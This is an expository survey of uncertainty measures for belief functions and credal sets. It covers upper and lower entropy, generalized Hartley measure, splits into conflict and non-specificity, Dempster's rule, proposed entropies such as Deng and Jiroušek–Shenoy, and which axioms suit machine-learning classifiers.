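None of the four measures has both weak sensitivity and monotonicity under mapping, but channel capacity, from Shannon's theory of communication, has both. Bronevich and Rozenberg do not consider it. Suppose a sender picks a distribution from the credal set, and a receiver sees one outcome drawn from it. The capacity is the largest average amount of information that the outcome can give about the sender's choice. It is zero only if the set contains a single distribution. Merging outcomes cannot give the receiver more information, so it never raises the capacity. The capacity is 1 bit for the two coins and 0.5 bits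 for the urn, because half the time the ball is blue and reveals nothing about the choice.

This capacity also satisfies both additivity properties and never exceeds upper entropy, so it has every property in the table except subadditivity and strong sensitivity. However, it does not always equal GH on belief functions. For example, when there are three outcomes and each pair has mass 1/3, GH is 1 bit and the capacity is 0.67 bits.

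## Can total uncertainty be divided into conflict and non-specificity?

Upper entropy gives a fair coin and an unknown coin the same value, one bit, so it cannot show which kind of uncertainty is present. In 1999, Klir still listed how to divide it into conflict and non-specificity as an open question. The solution later adopted was to start from upper entropy, subtract a measure of one part, and call the remainder the other part. This reversed the failed approach of the 1980s, in which researchers looked for two measures that add up to a good total.

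### Two ways to subtract

The first split goes back to Klir and Smith (2001), in *On Measuring Uncertainty and Uncertainty-Based Information*. It uses GH as the measure of non-specificity and treats the remainder as conflict:

S^∗ = GH + (S^∗ − GH)

For the urn, this divides 1.5 bits into 0.5 bits of non-specificity and 1 bit of conflict. Klir (2007), in *Uncertainty and Information*, recommends reporting the two numbers as a pair. With non-specificity listed first, a fair coin has the pair (0, 1) and an unknown coin has (1, 0).

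The remainder, upper entropy minus GH, is never negative for a belief function. Klir credits the proof to Smith's 2000 dissertation, but a short argument suffices. Dividing the mass of each set equally among its elements gives a distribution in the credal set. This distribution is a mixture of the uniform distributions on the sets, weighted by their masses. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of its components' entropies, which here is GH, so upper entropy is at least GH. The argument requires non-negative masses. In the race example, which has no mass function, GH1 exceeds upper entropy.

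The second split fixes conflict first. It uses the lower entropy S_∗, the smallest Shannon entropy of any distribution in the credal set, and treats the remaining gap as non-specificity:

S^∗ = S_∗ + (S^∗ − S_∗)

J. N. Kapur and colleagues studied this gap in the mid-1990s. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker, 2022) credits the split to a 2006 paper by Abellán, Klir and Moral. Entropy is concave, so its minimum over the credal set lies at a corner. The urn's credal set is a line segment with an entropy of 1 bit at each end, so its conflict is 1 bit and its gap is 0.5 bits, the same as in the first split.

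Lower entropy can naturally be interpreted as conflict. It is zero exactly when some outcome belongs to every set that carries mass, which means that all the evidence could be right at once. Dissonance lacks this property because it is zero in the earlier example with mass 1/3 on each pair of three outcomes, even though no outcome belongs to all three pairs. Lower entropy is 0.918 bits in that example. The remainder S^∗ − GH lacks the property too. If mass 0.7 supports "not spam" and mass 0.3 is on both possibilities, the remainder is 0.58 bits even though no evidence contradicts "not spam".

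### Klir's defence

Researchers had already considered lower entropy as a conflict measure and, according to Klir, dismissed it because it is not subadditive, either alone or added to GH. In the earlier example, mass 0.5 supports "both components work" and mass 0.5 supports "at least one is broken". GH plus lower entropy is 1.792 bits for the pair, but the values for the two components sum to only 1 bit. If the gap between upper and lower entropy replaces GH, the total equals upper entropy, which is 1.792 bits for the pair and sums to 2 bits for the components. This total is subadditive, even though it still uses lower entropy as the conflict measure.

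The axioms support the four parts unequally. For belief functions, GH is the only measure that satisfies a full list of axioms. Lower entropy equals Shannon entropy for a single distribution, but it is neither monotone nor subadditive. The other two parts are defined only by subtraction. The gap is monotone, continuous and, with a suitable definition of independence, additive, but it is not subadditive even for belief functions.

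Suppose two components share a power supply. A belief function assigns mass 0.4 to "both work", 0.4 to "both are broken", and the remaining 0.2 to the set of all four joint states.

| In bits | Upper entropy | GH | Upper entropy − GH | Lower entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each component | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| Sum for the two | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.942 | 0.058 |
| The pair | 1.722 | 0.4 | 1.322 | 0.971 | 0.751 |

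The gap is thirteen times as large for the pair as for the components added together. Klir accepts such violations, arguing that the axioms must hold for the total and that "it does not matter" whether each component satisfies them. The example of the two switches supports this view for conflict, since all the conflict there is in the connection between the switches.

This defence removes an objection to both splits but gives no reason to choose either. Whatever quantity is subtracted from upper entropy, even an arbitrary one, that quantity and the remainder add up to the total. Klir saw this and suggested that some of the conflict measures rejected in the 1990s could be reinstated on the same grounds.

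Bronevich and Klir's axioms require non-specificity to be monotone and to be zero for a single distribution, and they require conflict to be zero when all the mass is on one set. These conditions rule out an arbitrary split such as half and half, which would give a fair coin 0.5 bits of non-specificity. Bronevich and Rozenberg point out that both standard splits meet the conditions on belief functions. Every weighted average of the two also meets them, because averaging preserves each condition, so the axioms allow infinitely many ways to divide the same total. For credal sets, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) reports that no one has yet found a split in which all three measures have good theoretical properties.

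### Why the gap depends on location

Both splits entered machine learning as ways to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and the survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* presents them side by side. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) explains that the entropy gap remains common because it is simple to compute and comes with a split. For the convex hull of an ensemble, however, only lower entropy is simple to compute. It is the smallest entropy of any member, while upper entropy requires an optimisation for each prediction. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* reports average times per test set over 59 data sets with at most ten classes: about 0.001 seconds for lower entropy, 9.3 seconds for upper entropy and 8.7 seconds for GH.

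A more serious problem is that the gap depends on the credal set's location as well as its size. Suppose an email filter puts the probability of spam between 0 and 0.3 for one message and between 0.3 and 0.6 for another. With two classes, GH equals the width of the interval, so it is 0.3 for both messages.

| In bits | Spam probability 0 to 0.3 | Spam probability 0.3 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper entropy | 0.88 | 1 |
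| GH | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Upper entropy − GH | 0.58 | 0.7 |
| Lower entropy | 0 | 0.88 |
| Gap | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The gap is more than seven times as large for the first message. The entropy of a yes-or-no question rises steeply when the probability of "yes" is near 0 and is almost flat when it is near one half. An increase in probability from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.081 bits, while an increase from 0.49 to 0.5 adds only 0.0003. An interval that starts at 0 therefore covers a wider range of entropies than an interval of the same width around one half.

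The gap ranks the two messages in the wrong order for prediction. Every distribution for the first message makes "not spam" more probable, so the filter's best guess is the same whichever distribution is correct. For the second message, some distributions favour "spam" and others "not spam", so learning the true probability could change the prediction. Yet someone who used the gap to decide which message to send to a human, or which kind of message to collect more examples of, would pick the first. Hüllermeier and colleagues attribute the problem to entropy's sensitivity to rare events. This sensitivity suits communication, where rare events affect the length of a code, but the critical probabilities for a binary classifier are those around one half.

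GH avoids this reversal, but it gives both messages the same value, so it doesn't rank the second as harder either. The remainder S^∗ − GH is higher for the second message, but its value of 0.7 bits is below the minimum entropy in that message's credal set, which is 0.88 bits. The remainder therefore cannot be the amount of randomness in the outcome under any distribution in that set.

Location also explains why the urn's gap rises from 0.5 bits to 1 when blue and green merge into one outcome, as in Bronevich and Rozenberg's example. The probability of red still lies between 0 and 0.5, so the doubt about the distribution is unchanged and GH stays at 0.5 bits. But the known probability of blue had guaranteed at least 1 bit of entropy, and merging removes that guarantee. If the gap measured epistemic uncertainty, ignoring the difference between blue and green would double that uncertainty.

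The gap can also fail to respond to evidence, the fault the splits were meant to repair. Klir's 1999 criticism of upper entropy used an example with two outcomes, with mass a on x1 and the rest on the set containing both. As a grows from 0 to 0.5, upper entropy stays at 1 bit, and lower entropy stays at 0 because x1 could still have probability 1. The second split therefore gives 1 bit of non-specificity and no conflict for every a in this range, whereas in the first split non-specificity falls from 1 bit to 0.5.

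### Adding unlike quantities

Hüllermeier and colleagues also question whether total uncertainty should be a sum at all. They ask why GH, which concerns how precisely the distribution is known, should be commensurable with Shannon entropy, which concerns how random the outcomes are under a given distribution. Both are in bits, but that isn't enough to justify adding them with equal weight, because Bronevich and Klir's axioms for belief functions leave open how much more uncertain an unknown coin is than a fair one. The usual equal weighting is therefore an extra assumption.

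Pellegrini and Brunelli make a related criticism of additive measures in general. A plain sum weights conflict and non-specificity equally and lets a decrease in one fully offset an increase in the other. They note that researchers on uncertainty measures have never discussed when such a model is valid. They also object that the two terms often have different ranges. This applies to some older sums, but not to the two standard splits, where all four parts range from 0 to log₂|X|.

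Complete ignorance is the hardest case for an additive split. If nothing is known about the outcome, total uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. When these maxima are equal, aleatoric uncertainty must be zero, as it is under both standard splits. Hüllermeier and colleagues consider this meaningless, because a learner that knows nothing also doesn't know how random the outcome is. For example, an unknown coin could be fair or have two heads.

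There is no evidence about the unknown coin, so zero is a reasonable value for conflict within the evidence. Bronevich and Klir require this value in their boundary condition. But if a researcher relabels conflict as aleatoric uncertainty, the zero implies that the outcome is not random.

A larger total would avoid the zero. Maeda and Ichihashi's sum gives an unknown coin 2 bits, made up of 1 bit of GH and 1 bit of upper entropy. But this assigns the unknown coin as much randomness as a fair coin, which is no better supported than assigning it none. The learner doesn't know how random the coin is, so no single value is justified.

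### Aleatoric uncertainty as an interval

Hüllermeier and colleagues propose interpreting lower entropy, S_∗, as a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty. If more information eventually reduces the credal set to one of its members, the entropy of that distribution will be at least S_∗. The value of zero for an unknown coin therefore means only that no randomness is guaranteed to remain.

This reading also explains why lower entropy isn't monotone. If tosses of a coin show that its chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, the lower entropy rises from 0 to 0.971 bits, and it would reach 1 bit if they could show that the coin is exactly fair. A lower bound should rise as knowledge improves, so an axiom for a measure of uncertainty need not apply to a bound on that measure. Hüllermeier and colleagues take this as support for Klir's view that only the total has to satisfy the axioms.

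They then suggest giving up the split. Aleatoric uncertainty becomes the interval from S_∗ to S^∗, which is 0 to 1 bit for the unknown coin, 0.971 to 1 for the coin with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and exactly 1 for the fair coin. Upper entropy is then the most randomness the credal set allows, and nothing has to be added to or subtracted from it. Epistemic uncertainty is a separate number, and they consider both GH and the gap meaningful measures of it. GH measures doubt about the distribution, and the gap, which is the length of the interval, measures doubt about the distribution's entropy. Under this meaning of the gap, the values for the two emails are correct, because the filter's output leaves more doubt about how random the first message's label is, even though it leaves less doubt about the distribution itself.

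The bounds hold only if the true distribution is in the credal set, which an ensemble does not guarantee. A single overconfident network can pull the ensemble's lower entropy close to zero, even if the other networks predict probabilities close to one half. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025), which uses the second split for its own predictor, warns against interpreting the size of the gap without considering how the credal set was formed.

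*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* adopts the interval idea but uses a measure of randomness other than entropy. It defines aleatoric uncertainty as the set of values this measure takes across the distributions in the credal set. Because a credal set is connected, a continuous measure takes every value between its minimum and maximum, so these two endpoints fully describe the set of values. Reducing them to one number amounts to choosing among the distributions, a choice the credal set is meant to leave open.

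Some tasks still require that choice. A classifier that sets aside its most uncertain cases has to rank its cases, and their intervals often overlap. In its experiments, *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* ranks cases by the lower endpoint and uses the upper endpoint only to break ties. Under this rule, the coin with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 counts as more aleatorically uncertain than the unknown coin. The unknown coin is again at the bottom of the ranking, where only the tie-break separates it from a coin that is certain to land heads.

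## Which axioms do researchers on belief functions dispute?

Researchers on belief functions have never agreed on a list of axioms, and some of their lists contradict each other. Klir and Wierman's requirements give total ignorance the same uncertainty as a uniform distribution. Other lists require total ignorance to have strictly greater uncertainty, so no measure can satisfy both. Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what a belief function means. Upper entropy and the monotonicity axiom rest on the assumption that it stands for a credal set, but some researchers think this reading conflicts with the theory's method of combining evidence.

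### Dempster's rule of combination

Dempster's rule combines two mass functions that represent distinct pieces of evidence:

1. For each set A with mass in the first and each set B with mass in the second, assign the product m₁(A) m₂(B) to the intersection A ∩ B.
2. Discard the products for which A and B have no element in common.
3. Divide the remaining masses by their total, K, so that they sum to 1.

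In symbols, for every non-empty set C,

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(C) = (1/K) Σ m₁(A) m₂(B) over all A, B with A ∩ B = C

An example from Jiroušek and Shenoy amounts to two sensors that each indicate which of three machines has failed. Each sensor has a 50% chance of working, and a broken sensor's reading provides no information. The first sensor indicates x1 and the second indicates x2. Each reading therefore puts mass 0.5 on the machine it indicates and 0.5 on the set of all three. The readings contradict each other, so the sensors can't both be working. Three equally probable cases remain: only the first works, only the second works, or neither does. Dempster's rule therefore gives mass 1/3 to {x1}, 1/3 to {x2} and 1/3 to the whole set.

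If the two mass functions stand for credal sets, the first requires p(x1) ≥ 0.5 and the second requires p(x2) ≥ 0.5. Only the distribution (0.5, 0.5, 0) meets both conditions. It gives the third machine a probability of 0, but Dempster's rule gives that machine a plausibility of 1/3. Jiroušek and Shenoy conclude that a theory that uses Dempster's rule cannot interpret a mass function as a credal set. They accept other interpretations, including one that treats evidence as a randomly coded message. Researchers who keep the credal-set interpretation need a different rule, such as one that Fagin and Halpern proposed.

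Upper entropy is 1.5 bits for each sensor alone. Intersecting the credal sets lowers it to 1 bit, but Dempster's rule raises it to 1.585 bits. Jiroušek and Kratochvíl believe that combined evidence should be more informative than either piece alone. In a small test with 200 random cases, upper entropy met this condition for only 65% of the pairs. They leave open whether several other measures always meet it, but no measure that equals Shannon entropy for probability distributions can. Even in ordinary probability theory, contradictory evidence can leave us less certain than either piece did. For example, Dempster's rule combines (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) into (0.5, 0.5), which raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

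### An entropy based on plausibilities

In their 2016 paper, Jiroušek and Shenoy replaced Klir and Wierman's requirements with five of their own:

- Uncertainty is never negative, and it is zero only if all the mass is on one outcome.
- Total ignorance is more uncertain than anything else.
- Total ignorance is more uncertain when there are more possible outcomes.
- For a probability distribution, the measure equals Shannon entropy.
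- U(m₁ ⊕ m₂) = U(m₁) + U(m₂) if m₁ and m₂ concern different variables.

They dropped set consistency and the range requirement because these force ignorance and a uniform distribution to be equally uncertain. The last requirement is stated using Dempster's rule, but it is equivalent to Klir and Wierman's additivity because, when two mass functions concern different variables, no intersection is empty and the rule multiplies their masses.

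Jiroušek and Shenoy also require a measure to be consistent with the meaning of belief functions under Dempster's rule, but they could not turn this into a formal axiom. Their journal version, *A new definition of entropy of belief functions in the Dempster–Shafer theory* (2017), has six properties, two of which adapt the list to the theory's philosophy.

Their measure adds GH to the Shannon entropy of the normalised plausibilities:

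U(m) = −Σ λ(x) log₂ λ(x) + GH(m), where λ(x) = Pl({x}) / Σ Pl({y})

In the urn, each colour has plausibility 0.5, so λ is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The total is 1.585 + 0.5 = 2.085 bits. Under total ignorance about n outcomes, both terms equal log₂ n, so the total is 2 log₂ n, or 2 bits for an unknown coin.

They chose λ because it is consistent with Dempster's rule. Combining two mass functions and then normalising the plausibilities gives the same distribution as normalising each function's plausibilities first and then multiplying the results as in Bayes' theorem. Cobb and Shenoy argue that this makes λ the correct way to turn a belief function into a probability distribution. The main alternative is the pignistic distribution, which divides the mass of each set equally among its elements.

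An example with 70 outcomes shows how much the two can differ. The evidence puts mass 0.30 on x1, 0.01 on x2, and 0.69 on the set of all outcomes except x1. The pignistic distribution gives x1 a probability of 0.30 and x2 a probability of 0.02, a ratio of 15 to 1. A second, distinct piece of evidence with the same masses should square this ratio, giving 225. But combining the two pieces with Dempster's rule gives a pignistic ratio of only 4.33. With λ, x2 is 2.33 times as probable as x1 at first and 2.33² times after the second piece of evidence.

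A drawback is that λ gives x1 a probability of 0.006, although the belief in x1 is 0.30. The same problem occurs in the urn example, where λ gives blue a probability of 1/3 although exactly half the balls are blue. Dezert and Tchamova reject the measure because λ can lie outside the interval between belief and plausibility. This objection is decisive if belief is a lower limit on an unknown probability. Jiroušek and Shenoy deny that belief is such a limit, and they care more about consistency with Dempster's rule.

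Jiroušek and Shenoy concede that their measure is not subadditive. Suppose the four joint states of two yes-or-no variables have masses 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, and the whole set has mass 0.2. The measure is 2.35 bits for the pair, more than the 2.32 bits for the two variables added together. Jiroušek and Shenoy consider subadditivity important and left it out of their requirements only because they could not achieve it. The measure was subadditive in 98.2% of Jiroušek and Kratochvíl's 2,000 random tests.

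Maeda and Ichihashi's measure, upper entropy plus GH, meets all five requirements and is also subadditive. Jiroušek and Shenoy reject it only because upper entropy depends on the credal set, so their choice between the two measures rests on the one requirement they could not formalise.

### A chain rule for belief functions

Shannon's chain rule has no direct equivalent for belief functions, because many joint mass functions cannot be split into a marginal and a conditional part. Jiroušek and Shenoy (2018), in *A Decomposable Entropy of Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, designed a second measure that obeys the rule whenever such a split exists. It uses the commonality Q(A), which is the total mass of the sets that contain A:

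H_d(m) = Σ (−1)^|A| Q(A) log₂ Q(A) over all non-empty A

Dempster's rule multiplies commonalities and then rescales the result. No rescaling is necessary when the rule combines a marginal for X with a conditional for Y given X into a joint mass function. The logarithm in H_d turns the product into a sum, so H_d(X,Y) = H_d(X) + H_d(Y|X).

In the urn, red, green, blue and the set {red, green} each have commonality 0.5, and all other sets have commonality 0. The single colours contribute 0.5 bits each and the pair contributes −0.5, so H_d is 1 bit, which covers the urn's conflict but not its non-specificity. H_d is zero whenever some outcome belongs to every set that carries mass, so it is zero for total ignorance. Jiroušek and Shenoy take this as a sign that H_d measures dissonance. The abstract of the later *On properties of a new decomposable entropy of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* (2020)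 also concludes that definitions of this sort measure dissonance, not uncertainty.

H_d can also be negative. With three outcomes and mass 1/3 on each pair, it is −0.415 bits. Jiroušek and Shenoy conjectured that it is always above −1, but *Mutual Information and Kullback-Leibler Divergence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*, a July 2025 working paper by Shenoy and Kratochvíl, gives an example with seven outcomes where it is −1.06.

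Shenoy and Kratochvíl define the information X gives about Y as H_d(Y) − H_d(Y|X). If X has mass 1/3 on each pair of three outcomes and Y is an exact copy of X, then H_d(Y|X) is zero and the information is −0.415 bits. Shenoy and Kratochvíl do not consider negative entropy a serious drawback, because Shannon's entropy for continuous variables can also be negative. But Shannon's mutual information is never negative, even for continuous variables. They conjecture that their measure is never negative either, provided that H_d(X) is not negative.

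### Pignistic entropy and Deng entropy

Other researchers looked for measures that are easier to compute than upper entropy. In 2006 Anne-Laure Jousselme and colleagues proposed the Shannon entropy of the pignistic distribution, π:

U(m) = −Σ π(x) log₂ π(x), where π(x) = Σ m(A)/|A| over all A that contain x

For the urn, π is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), so the entropy is 1.5 bits. The measure satisfies probability consistency, set consistency, range and additivity. The original paper also presented it as subadditive, but George Klir and Harold Lewis replied in 2008 that it is not.

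The two machine components from the earlier counterexample show why. Pignistic entropy is 1.746 bits for the pair, but the entropies of the separate components sum to only 0.943 + 0.658 = 1.600 bits. The claim "at least one is broken" has mass 0.34 and covers three joint states, and the first component works in only one of them. Dividing the mass equally among these states therefore assigns a third of it to "the first works". For the first component alone, the claim is uninformative, so "the first works" gets half of the mass. The probability that the first component works is therefore 0.583 in the joint calculation and 0.64 in the separate one.

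Pignistic entropy also violates monotonicity. Suppose 0.95 of the mass is on one of two outcomes and 0.05 is on the set of both. Moving the 0.05 to the other outcome makes the evidence more specific, but the entropy rises from 0.169 to 0.286 bits. Jiroušek and Kratochvíl show that even with GH added, the total still rises, from 0.219 to 0.286 bits.

Yong Deng's entropy, published in 2016, does not require choosing a probability distribution at all. Deng and Deng (2015), in *Transformation of basic probability assignments to probabilities*, give the formula

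E_d(m) = −Σ m(A) log₂ [m(A) / (2^|A| − 1)]

and explain 2^|A| − 1 as the potential number of states in A. It is the number of non-empty subsets of A. For the urn, the formula gives 0.5 log₂ (3/0.5) + 0.5 log₂ (1/0.5) = 1.79 bits. The explanation fits poorly with the assumption that exactly one outcome is true, since a set of three outcomes then has three possible states and not seven.

Joaquín Abellán analysed this entropy in 2017. As Moral-García and Abellán report, it satisfies probability consistency but not set consistency, range, subadditivity, additivity or monotonicity. Two unknown coins are enough to show four of these failures. One coin has log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, which exceeds the 1 bit that set consistency and range allow. The pair has log₂ 15 = 3.907 bits, more than the 3.170 bits for the coins added together, so the measure is neither additive nor subadditive. (Jiroušek and Shenoy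 had written that any measure on a logarithmic scale is additive.)

Deng entropy violates monotonicity. It is lower for total ignorance about three outcomes than for mass 1/3 on each pair, even though the credal set for total ignorance contains every distribution. The table compares the measures in bits.

| Measure | Unknown coin | Urn | 1/3 on each pair of three outcomes | Total ignorance, three outcomes |
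|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper entropy | 1 | 1.5 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Upper entropy + GH | 2 | 2 | 2.585 | 3.170 |
| Plausibility entropy + GH | 2 | 2.085 | 2.585 | 3.170 |
| Decomposable entropy | 0 | 1 | −0.415 | 0 |
| Pignistic entropy | 1 | 1.5 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Deng entropy | 1.585 | 1.792 | 3.170 | 2.807 |

### Monotonicity and requirements on behaviour

Abellán and Masegosa added monotonicity to Klir and Wierman's five requirements in a 2008 study, which Moral-García and Abellán summarise. The question of monotonicity arises for belief functions because one credal set can lie inside another, but not for Shannon entropy, because one probability distribution never contains another.

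Abellán and Masegosa also separated these mathematical properties from requirements on how a measure behaves in use. In Moral-García and Abellán's version, a measure should:

- not be too complex to compute;
- divide into conflict and non-specificity;
- respond to changes in the evidence, either directly or through these two parts;
- extend to theories more general than belief functions.

The first three requirements came from Klir's criticisms of upper entropy, although upper entropy satisfies the third as worded, despite being insensitive. Moral-García and Abellán judge that upper entropy meets every requirement except the one on computation.

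Upper entropy violates the stricter monotonicity that Jiroušek and Kratochvíl require, which says uncertainty must decrease whenever mass moves from a set to one of its subsets. The plausibility-based measure also violates it, although Moral-García and Abellán had listed that measure as monotone. In Jiroušek and Kratochvíl's counterexample, a mass of 0.02 moves to a subset that leaves out the most plausible outcome. GH falls by 0.008 bits, but the plausibilities become more even and their entropy rises by 0.011. Jiroušek and Kratochvíl had to construct this case by hand because the failure never occurred in 2,000 random tests.

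They also state a theorem that such moves can turn any belief function into any other that gives no event less belief. The earlier example that separates B4 from R6 is a counterexample. The mass function with 0.5 on {x1, x2} and 0.5 on {x2, x3} cannot be turned into the one with 0.5 on {x2} and 0.5 on all three outcomes, because moving mass to subsets cannot put any on the whole set. Yet the second mass function gives no event less belief than the first. Testing a measure on single moves of mass therefore does not test monotonicity for credal sets in general.

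As a substitute for upper entropy, Moral-García and Abellán propose the maximum entropy within the belief intervals of the single outcomes. This measure is easier to compute, but it is subadditive only if the marginals are redefined. They defend it by arguing that intervals represent uncertainty better than masses do.

Moral-García and Abellán illustrate the redefinition with two variables, the first with three values and the second with two. According to the marginal mass function, the third value of the first variable has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. If we keep only the intervals for the six joint outcomes and add up the two that include this value, the limits become 0 and 0.6. Moral-García and Abellán define the marginals by these wider intervals. This makes subadditivity easier to satisfy, because wider intervals can only raise the uncertainty of the separate variables.

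Moral-García and Abellán (2021), in *Required mathematical properties and behaviors of uncertainty measures on belief intervals*, generalized this approach by adapting the list of requirements for mass functions to interval-based measures. They found that only their own measure meets every requirement. This supports their measure over other interval-based ones, but someone who wants subadditivity for the original mass functions still needs upper entropy.

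### Four desiderata and 45 measures

Dezert and Tchamova shortened the list to four conditions and tested 45 published measures against them:

- D1: uncertainty is zero if all the mass is on one outcome.
- D2: total ignorance is more uncertain when there are more outcomes.
- D3: the measure equals Shannon entropy for probability distributions.
- D4: total ignorance is more uncertain than any other state of evidence.

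Forty of the 45 measures fail at least one condition. Upper entropy and pignistic entropy violate D4 because they give ignorance the same value as a uniform distribution. Deng entropy violates D4 more seriously because it can assign less uncertainty to ignorance than to partial knowledge. Dezert and Tchamova complain about how many variants of Deng entropy have appeared since 2016.

The five that pass include upper entropy plus GH and the plausibility-based measure of Jiroušek and Shenoy. All five add a term for non-specificity to the Shannon entropy of some chosen distribution. Dezert and Tchamova reject these too, because they see no good reason to prefer one distribution over another or to assume that conflict and non-specificity add up. They also object to the results of Dempster's rule when the evidence conflicts. In an example by Lotfi Zadeh, one source gives 0.99 to x1 and 0.01 to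 x2, and the other gives 0.99 to x3 and 0.01 to x2. The rule assigns all the mass to x2, so any measure that satisfies D1 gives zero uncertainty even though the two sources almost completely disagree.

Dezert and Tchamova leave out subadditivity, which they consider incompatible with D4 in general. They argue that a joint mass function can put mass on many sets that the marginals cannot reproduce, and they ask why ignorance about 40 pairs should be no greater than ignorance about 5 values plus ignorance about 8. With the Hartley measure, or any multiple of it, the two amounts are equal, because log 40 = log 5 + log 8. Upper entropy plus GH is subadditive and satisfies all four of their conditions, so subadditivity is compatible with D4.

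The four conditions also require total ignorance to have the maximum uncertainty, but they don't fix its value. Dezert and Tchamova discuss three newer measures by Zhang and colleagues that satisfy all four conditions, yet give 3.17, 2.81 and 3 bits for total ignorance about three outcomes.

### Independence under Dempster's rule

Jiroušek and Kratochvíl (2025) also require that equality in subadditivity hold only for independent variables, so that an uncertainty measure can be used to detect independence. Under Dempster's rule, two variables are independent when their joint mass function is the combination of its marginals. None of the 25 measures they compare meets this requirement together with probability consistency and strict monotonicity.

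Upper entropy plus GH comes closest, but it fails on one example. Suppose a message that two lamps are both on has a 25% chance of being reliable. The joint mass function puts 0.25 on that state and 0.75 on the set of all four states. Each lamp's marginal puts 0.25 on "on" and 0.75 on the set of both possibilities. The measure is 3.5 bits for the pair and 1.75 bits for each lamp, so the lamps' values add up to the pair's, as they would if the lamps were independent. But the lamps are not independent, because a reliable message settles both at once. Combining the marginals by Dempster's rule would put only 1/16 on "both on" and 3/16 on each case in which we learn about just one lamp.

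Jiroušek and Kratochvíl suggest that an information theory for belief functions may have to abandon Shannon's principles. In a pilot study, they measure the dependence between two variables as the distance between the joint mass function and the combination of its marginals. If the distance is zero only for identical mass functions, this measure is zero exactly when the variables are independent, and it does not require a subadditive entropy.

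## Which of these axioms apply to a predictor's output?

A classifier that outputs credal sets produces one for each input, and its users mostly want to know which inputs they can trust it on. The older axioms were meant for evidence on any subject, including evidence about several variables at once. Machine-learning researchers have adopted shortened versions of them. Three of these shorter lists, which differ from one another, come from Hüllermeier and colleagues (2022), *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025), and *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026), which shares authors with both of the others.

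| Axiom | 2022 list | 2025 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | yes | yes | yes |
| Continuity | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes |
| Probability consistency: value for a single distribution | Shannon entropy | zero | any function of the distribution |
| Subadditivity | listed, but doubted for prediction | listed, but "less relevant" for prediction | left out |
| Additivity | listed, but doubted for prediction | listed, but "less relevant" for prediction | left out |
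| Extreme points suffice | no | no | yes |

Hüllermeier and colleagues complain that researchers have proposed most uncertainty measures without any application in mind, whereas Shannon designed entropy for communication. They think the first three axioms are hard to dispute when applied to predictions, but they question the rest.

### Boundedness, continuity and monotonicity

For a fixed number of classes, boundedness follows from continuity, because the credal sets form a compact space and every continuous function on such a space is bounded. The axiom adds a requirement only if it also fixes the maximum. If the maximum is log K for K classes and a single distribution gets its Shannon entropy, a network that outputs equal probabilities gets the same uncertainty value as one that outputs the set of all distributions, which represents complete ignorance.

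Continuity means that a slight change in the networks' outputs changes the uncertainty only slightly. Measures that depend on which outcomes are possible lack this property, and they are useless for most neural classifiers. These classifiers usually end with a softmax function, which never gives a class a probability of exactly zero. Hartley entropy would therefore be log K for every input. Bronevich and Rozenberg's contradiction-based measure would always be zero, because no two outputs would be fully contradictory.

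Adding a network to an ensemble never shrinks the convex hull of the predictions, so under monotonicity it never lowers the uncertainty. An ensemble of fifty networks may therefore appear less certain than five of its members, even if it predicts better. Monotonicity is also little help in deciding which of two inputs is more uncertain, because the credal set for one rarely contains the credal set for the other. In the earlier email example, neither of the spam probability ranges, 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.6, contains the other.

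The gap between upper and lower entropy, S^∗ − S_∗, satisfies monotonicity, because enlarging a credal set cannot lower the maximum entropy or raise the minimum. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* states that the gap fails this axiom, and its appendix describes a credal set that grows without changing either value. The gap stays the same in that case, which monotonicity allows, since it only requires the larger set to be at least as uncertain.

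The appendix's example violates a stricter axiom, which requires uncertainty to rise whenever the credal set is enlarged. The paper's own measure, maximum mean imprecision, violates it too. For classification, this measure is the largest difference between the upper and lower probability of any event. It is 0.5 whether exactly half or at least half of the balls in the urn are known to be blue, although the second credal set contains the first. In contrast, the entropy gap rises from 0.5 to 1.5 bits between these two cases.

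The claim is right in a different sense. The 2025 list states monotonicity for lower probabilities rather than for sets, so two credal sets with the same lower probabilities must have the same uncertainty. The hull of the two forecasts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) has the same lower probabilities as the larger credal set of the corresponding belief function, but their entropy gaps are 0.285 and 0.290 bits respectively. The 2025 wording therefore rules out the entropy gap as a measure on hulls, although the version based on set inclusion does not.

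### Three versions of probability consistency

If all the networks in an ensemble output the same distribution, the credal set contains only that distribution. Probability consistency then requires the set's total uncertainty to equal the distribution's Shannon entropy.

Shannon entropy is a suitable value for total uncertainty, because a fair coin is hard to predict even for someone who knows it is fair. Upper entropy satisfies this version of the axiom, but GH does not, because it is zero whenever the credal set contains only one distribution. Hüllermeier and colleagues do not consider this a flaw, since they use GH to measure ignorance about the distribution, and a set with only one distribution represents no such ignorance.

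Zero is the suitable value for epistemic uncertainty, and Bronevich and Klir's boundary condition requires the same value for non-specificity. *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?* first lists the entropy version, then replaces it with the zero version because the paper covers only epistemic uncertainty. No measure can satisfy both versions, so the 2022 and 2025 lists describe different quantities, even though they cite mostly the same earlier work.

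For a credal set containing only one distribution p, the 2026 list allows the uncertainty to be any function of p, which lets one list cover both total and epistemic uncertainty. But this requirement excludes no measure, because the uncertainty of such a set cannot depend on anything except p.

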